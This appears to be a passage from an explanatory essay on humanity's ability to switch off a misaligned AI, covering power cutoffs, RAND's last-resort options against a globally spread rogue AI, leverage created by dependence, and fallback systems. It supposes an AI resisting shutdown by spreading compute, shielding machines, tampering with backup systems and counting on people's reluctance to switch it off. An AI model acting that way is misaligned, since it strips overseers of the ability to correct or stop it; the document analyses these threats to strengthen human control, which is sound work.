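Many suppliers can generate electricity, which makes withholding it a less reliable way to control an AI. An AI company might build its own gas plant, or spread its computing over many smaller sites that attract no attention. A government that cut off the grid supply would also have to shut down any backup generators and batteries.

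In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centers for reasons unrelated to misaligned AI. The pause suggests that public authorities are willing to hold up a very profitable industry, and that they can do it without asking each line crew to refuse. But withholding approval affects only data centers waiting to connect, so it could slow an AI's growth without cutting power to one already running.

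### The last resorts

If an AI had spread across the world and nobody could find all its copies, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure those copies share. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) assessed three such options. He chose ones that a single country could in principle carry out quickly, so none of them would require workers, companies or other governments to agree to refuse.

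One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere. The radiation creates an electromagnetic pulse, which can cause damaging surges in power lines and electronics across a large area. A nuclear weapon that the United States set off about 400 kilometers above the Pacific in 1962 knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometers away. The pulse could damage hospitals' servers as well as an AI's, and it could destroy the transformers that people would need to recover. An AI that had shielded some of its machines might fare better than its attackers.

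Another option is to shut down the internet everywhere. This could stop copies of the AI from communicating and spreading, but each copy would keep running as long as it had power. The internet has no central switch because it consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. A shutdown would also cut off the messages, news and payments that people might need to organize a response, and it could make it much harder to create the common knowledge that a mass refusal depends on.

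Vermeer's third option is to send specialized AI tools to find the rogue AI and disable it. This might do much less physical damage, but the tools would have to beat the AI at something it was probably very good at. People would also have to be confident that they could control any tools powerful enough to succeed.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a press summary of the paper, Vermeer found none of these options reliable or effective, and concluded that each involved great uncertainty, catastrophic collateral damage and severe practical obstacles. These findings concern an AI that has already spread across the world, so they don't mean that an operator would have trouble shutting down one in its own building. They do show that refusal becomes much harder and more damaging if people wait until an AI has spread.

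### Why people might not dare to switch it off

A threat to shut down an AI is credible only if the people making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. The more they rely on the AI, the less likely this is. The AI may need human workers to run chip factories and power plants while hospitals and banks depend on the AI, so each side can hurt the other.

Suppose people think a shutdown would do them 50 units of harm, and leaving a misaligned AI in place would do them 200. If they aren't sure this AI is misaligned, they expect to gain from shutting it down only if they think the chance is higher than 50/200, or 25%. If they see a few suspicious lines in a transcript and put the chance at 15%, the AI can expect them to leave it running.

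The harm from a shutdown would depend on what the AI was used for. If it checked card payments for fraud, banks would have to block many legitimate payments or accept more theft. If it read medical scans, some patients would wait too long for a diagnosis. If it planned deliveries for supermarkets that kept only a few days' worth of food, some shelves would soon be empty. The harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision, and many of them would demand that the government turn the AI back on.

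An accident in July 2024 gives a rough idea of what a sudden shutdown could do. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but recovery took days in many places because someone had to repair the computers by hand. Most of the world's computers kept working, and nobody was trying to prevent the repairs. A shutdown of an AI that ran much of finance, medicine and transport could last much longer, because the people who shut it down would be trying to keep it off.

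The damage would be worse if everyone relied on the same system. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become linked if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). A hospital that loses its AI can send patients to another hospital, unless that hospital used the same AI. They also argue that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself mean people permanently lose power. People may still have other systems to use, and institutions that can take the decisions back.

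Fallback systems can make the threat credible again by reducing the harm a shutdown would do. If hospitals, banks and delivery companies could manage without the AI well enough to cut that harm from 50 to 10, people would gain by shutting it down whenever they thought the chance of misalignment was above 5%, so the same 15% suspicion would be enough. False alarms would also do less harm, which matters because a 15% suspicion would be wrong 85% of the time.

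A fallback only has to cover the AI's most urgent work. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 1,000 scans a day, 200 of them urgent. If the hospital still employs enough radiologists to read 300, it can turn off the AI and delay the routine scans. If it has kept only enough to read 100, half of the urgent patients will go without a diagnosis that day. Cutting the staff to that level saves money, but the hospital gives up most of its ability to refuse to use the AI.

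Competition would push hospitals and companies to cut backup staff and spare stocks. A delivery company that pays standby dispatchers it may never need will have higher costs than one that relies entirely on AI. The dispatchers' skills will also fade if they never plan a route. Governments could require essential services to keep trained staff and spare stocks, much as they require banks to hold capital in case of a crisis.

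An older or simpler AI on separate machines could be a cheaper fallback. For example, a bank could keep its previous fraud detection system ready and accept that it would catch less fraud. This would help only if the older system didn't need the newer one to run or maintain it. The bank would also have to be confident that the AI it wanted to shut down had not tampered with the older system.

Nobody can be sure a fallback works until people have used it. A hospital could turn off its AI for one planned day a month, starting with routine scans, and turn it back on if patients were in danger. The staff would learn what they could no longer do without it while there was still time to practice. If the hospital managed for a day, the AI would also have more reason to believe the hospital could manage for a month.
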